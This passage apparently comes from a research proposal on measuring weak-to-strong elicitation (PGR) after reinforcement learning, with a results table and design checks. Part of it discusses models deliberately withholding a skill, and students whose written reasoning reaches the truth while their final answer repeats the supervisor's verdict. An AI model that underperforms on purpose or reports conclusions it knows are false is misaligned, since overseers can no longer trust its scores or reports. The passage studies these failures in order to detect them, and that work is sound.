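| 0 | 70 | 65 | 0.50 | 65 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 70 | 0.50 | 65 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 75 | 0.50 | 65 | 0.17 |

Both readings predict that PGR will not change on tasks where reinforcement learning did not improve performance. For example, the ceiling might stay at 80% and the student's score at 70%, which would keep PGR at 0.50. If PGR fell on these tasks too, reinforcement learning would have made the model harder to elicit in general, and the source of the skill would not explain the drop.

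The test works only if reinforcement learning also raises the ceiling, which is the model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels. Suppose the model's score before any fine-tuning rises from 62% to 78%, but the ceiling is 80% for every version. Reinforcement learning has then only sharpened a skill the model already had, because fine-tuning on correct labels could have brought it out from the start. Researchers should therefore also measure the base model's pass@256 and report results separately for problems it never solved in those 256 attempts. A fall in PGR confined to those problems would be the strongest evidence for the pessimistic reading.

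PGR could also fall because the student has moved further ahead of its supervisor, as it did with larger models in the 2023 chess experiments. To check this, researchers could train another copy of the base model on human-written worked solutions until its ceiling also reached 90%. If weak labels recovered half the gap for that copy but only a sixth for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the most likely reason would be how the skill was learned.

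With 1,000 test questions, the sampling error is small enough to distinguish 75% from 65%, but it can change PGR by 0.3 at the start, when the gap is only 10 points. Several training runs per version would help separate real changes from differences between runs.

An inexpensive first version of the study could use the text functions of Yuan, Chen and colleagues, since nobody had demonstrated those particular combinations of functions to the model. The weak supervisor could be a model that knows each function but often ignores one when several are chained together. Its mistakes would be predictable, so the study could also test whether students learn to repeat them. People can solve these problems easily, so success would be evidence against the leakage argument but would not show that weak labels can elicit superhuman skill.

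### Erased skills, visible reasoning and rewards

A low PGR in this study could mean that training on the weak labels destroyed the skill, rather than that the labels failed to elicit it. Direct imitation of a weaker model lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, and the same happened with the weakest supervisor in the study by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues. One check is to train a probe on the weak labels without changing the model. If the probe scored 75% and the fine-tuned student 65%, fine-tuning would have damaged or hidden something that the labels could pick out. Another check is to retrain the student on a few dozen correct examples. A quick return to 90% would suggest that the skill had survived.

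A model might also deliberately withhold a skill, and its scores alone might not distinguish that from a failure of elicitation.

Visible reasoning can cause the opposite error. Reinforcement learning teaches many models to write out long solutions before they answer. If a model works out the correct answer in writing, researchers only have to read it, and a PGR near 1 is almost no evidence about the weak labels. Forbidding written reasoning only partly solves this, because the new skill may consist largely of reasoning at length, in which case the ceiling might hardly rise. The study should report results with and without written reasoning, along with the model's score before it receives any labels.

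A model's visible reasoning may not be the source of its answer. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models often reached correct maths answers through steps that did not support them. A student trained on weak labels could likewise write a sound solution and then give the supervisor's verdict. Researchers should score the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer. A difference between them would show that the model had worked out the truth but had learned from the labels to report something else.

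In reinforcement learning, an automatic checker rewards correct answers if its answer key is right, whereas a human grader rewards answers that look correct. Training a model to satisfy human graders could therefore teach it to predict what people believe, and weak human labels might later elicit those predictions instead of correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues saw a simple form of this problem when they removed the checker and rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. One model improved for a while, then collapsed as its attempts converged on a single wrong answer, which was rewarded because the attempts agreed. Researchers could separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning in general by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the checker's verdicts and the other with the weak supervisor's. If PGR later fell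 only for the copy trained on the supervisor's verdicts, the reward would be the cause, and it might still be possible to elicit skills learned from a reliable checker.
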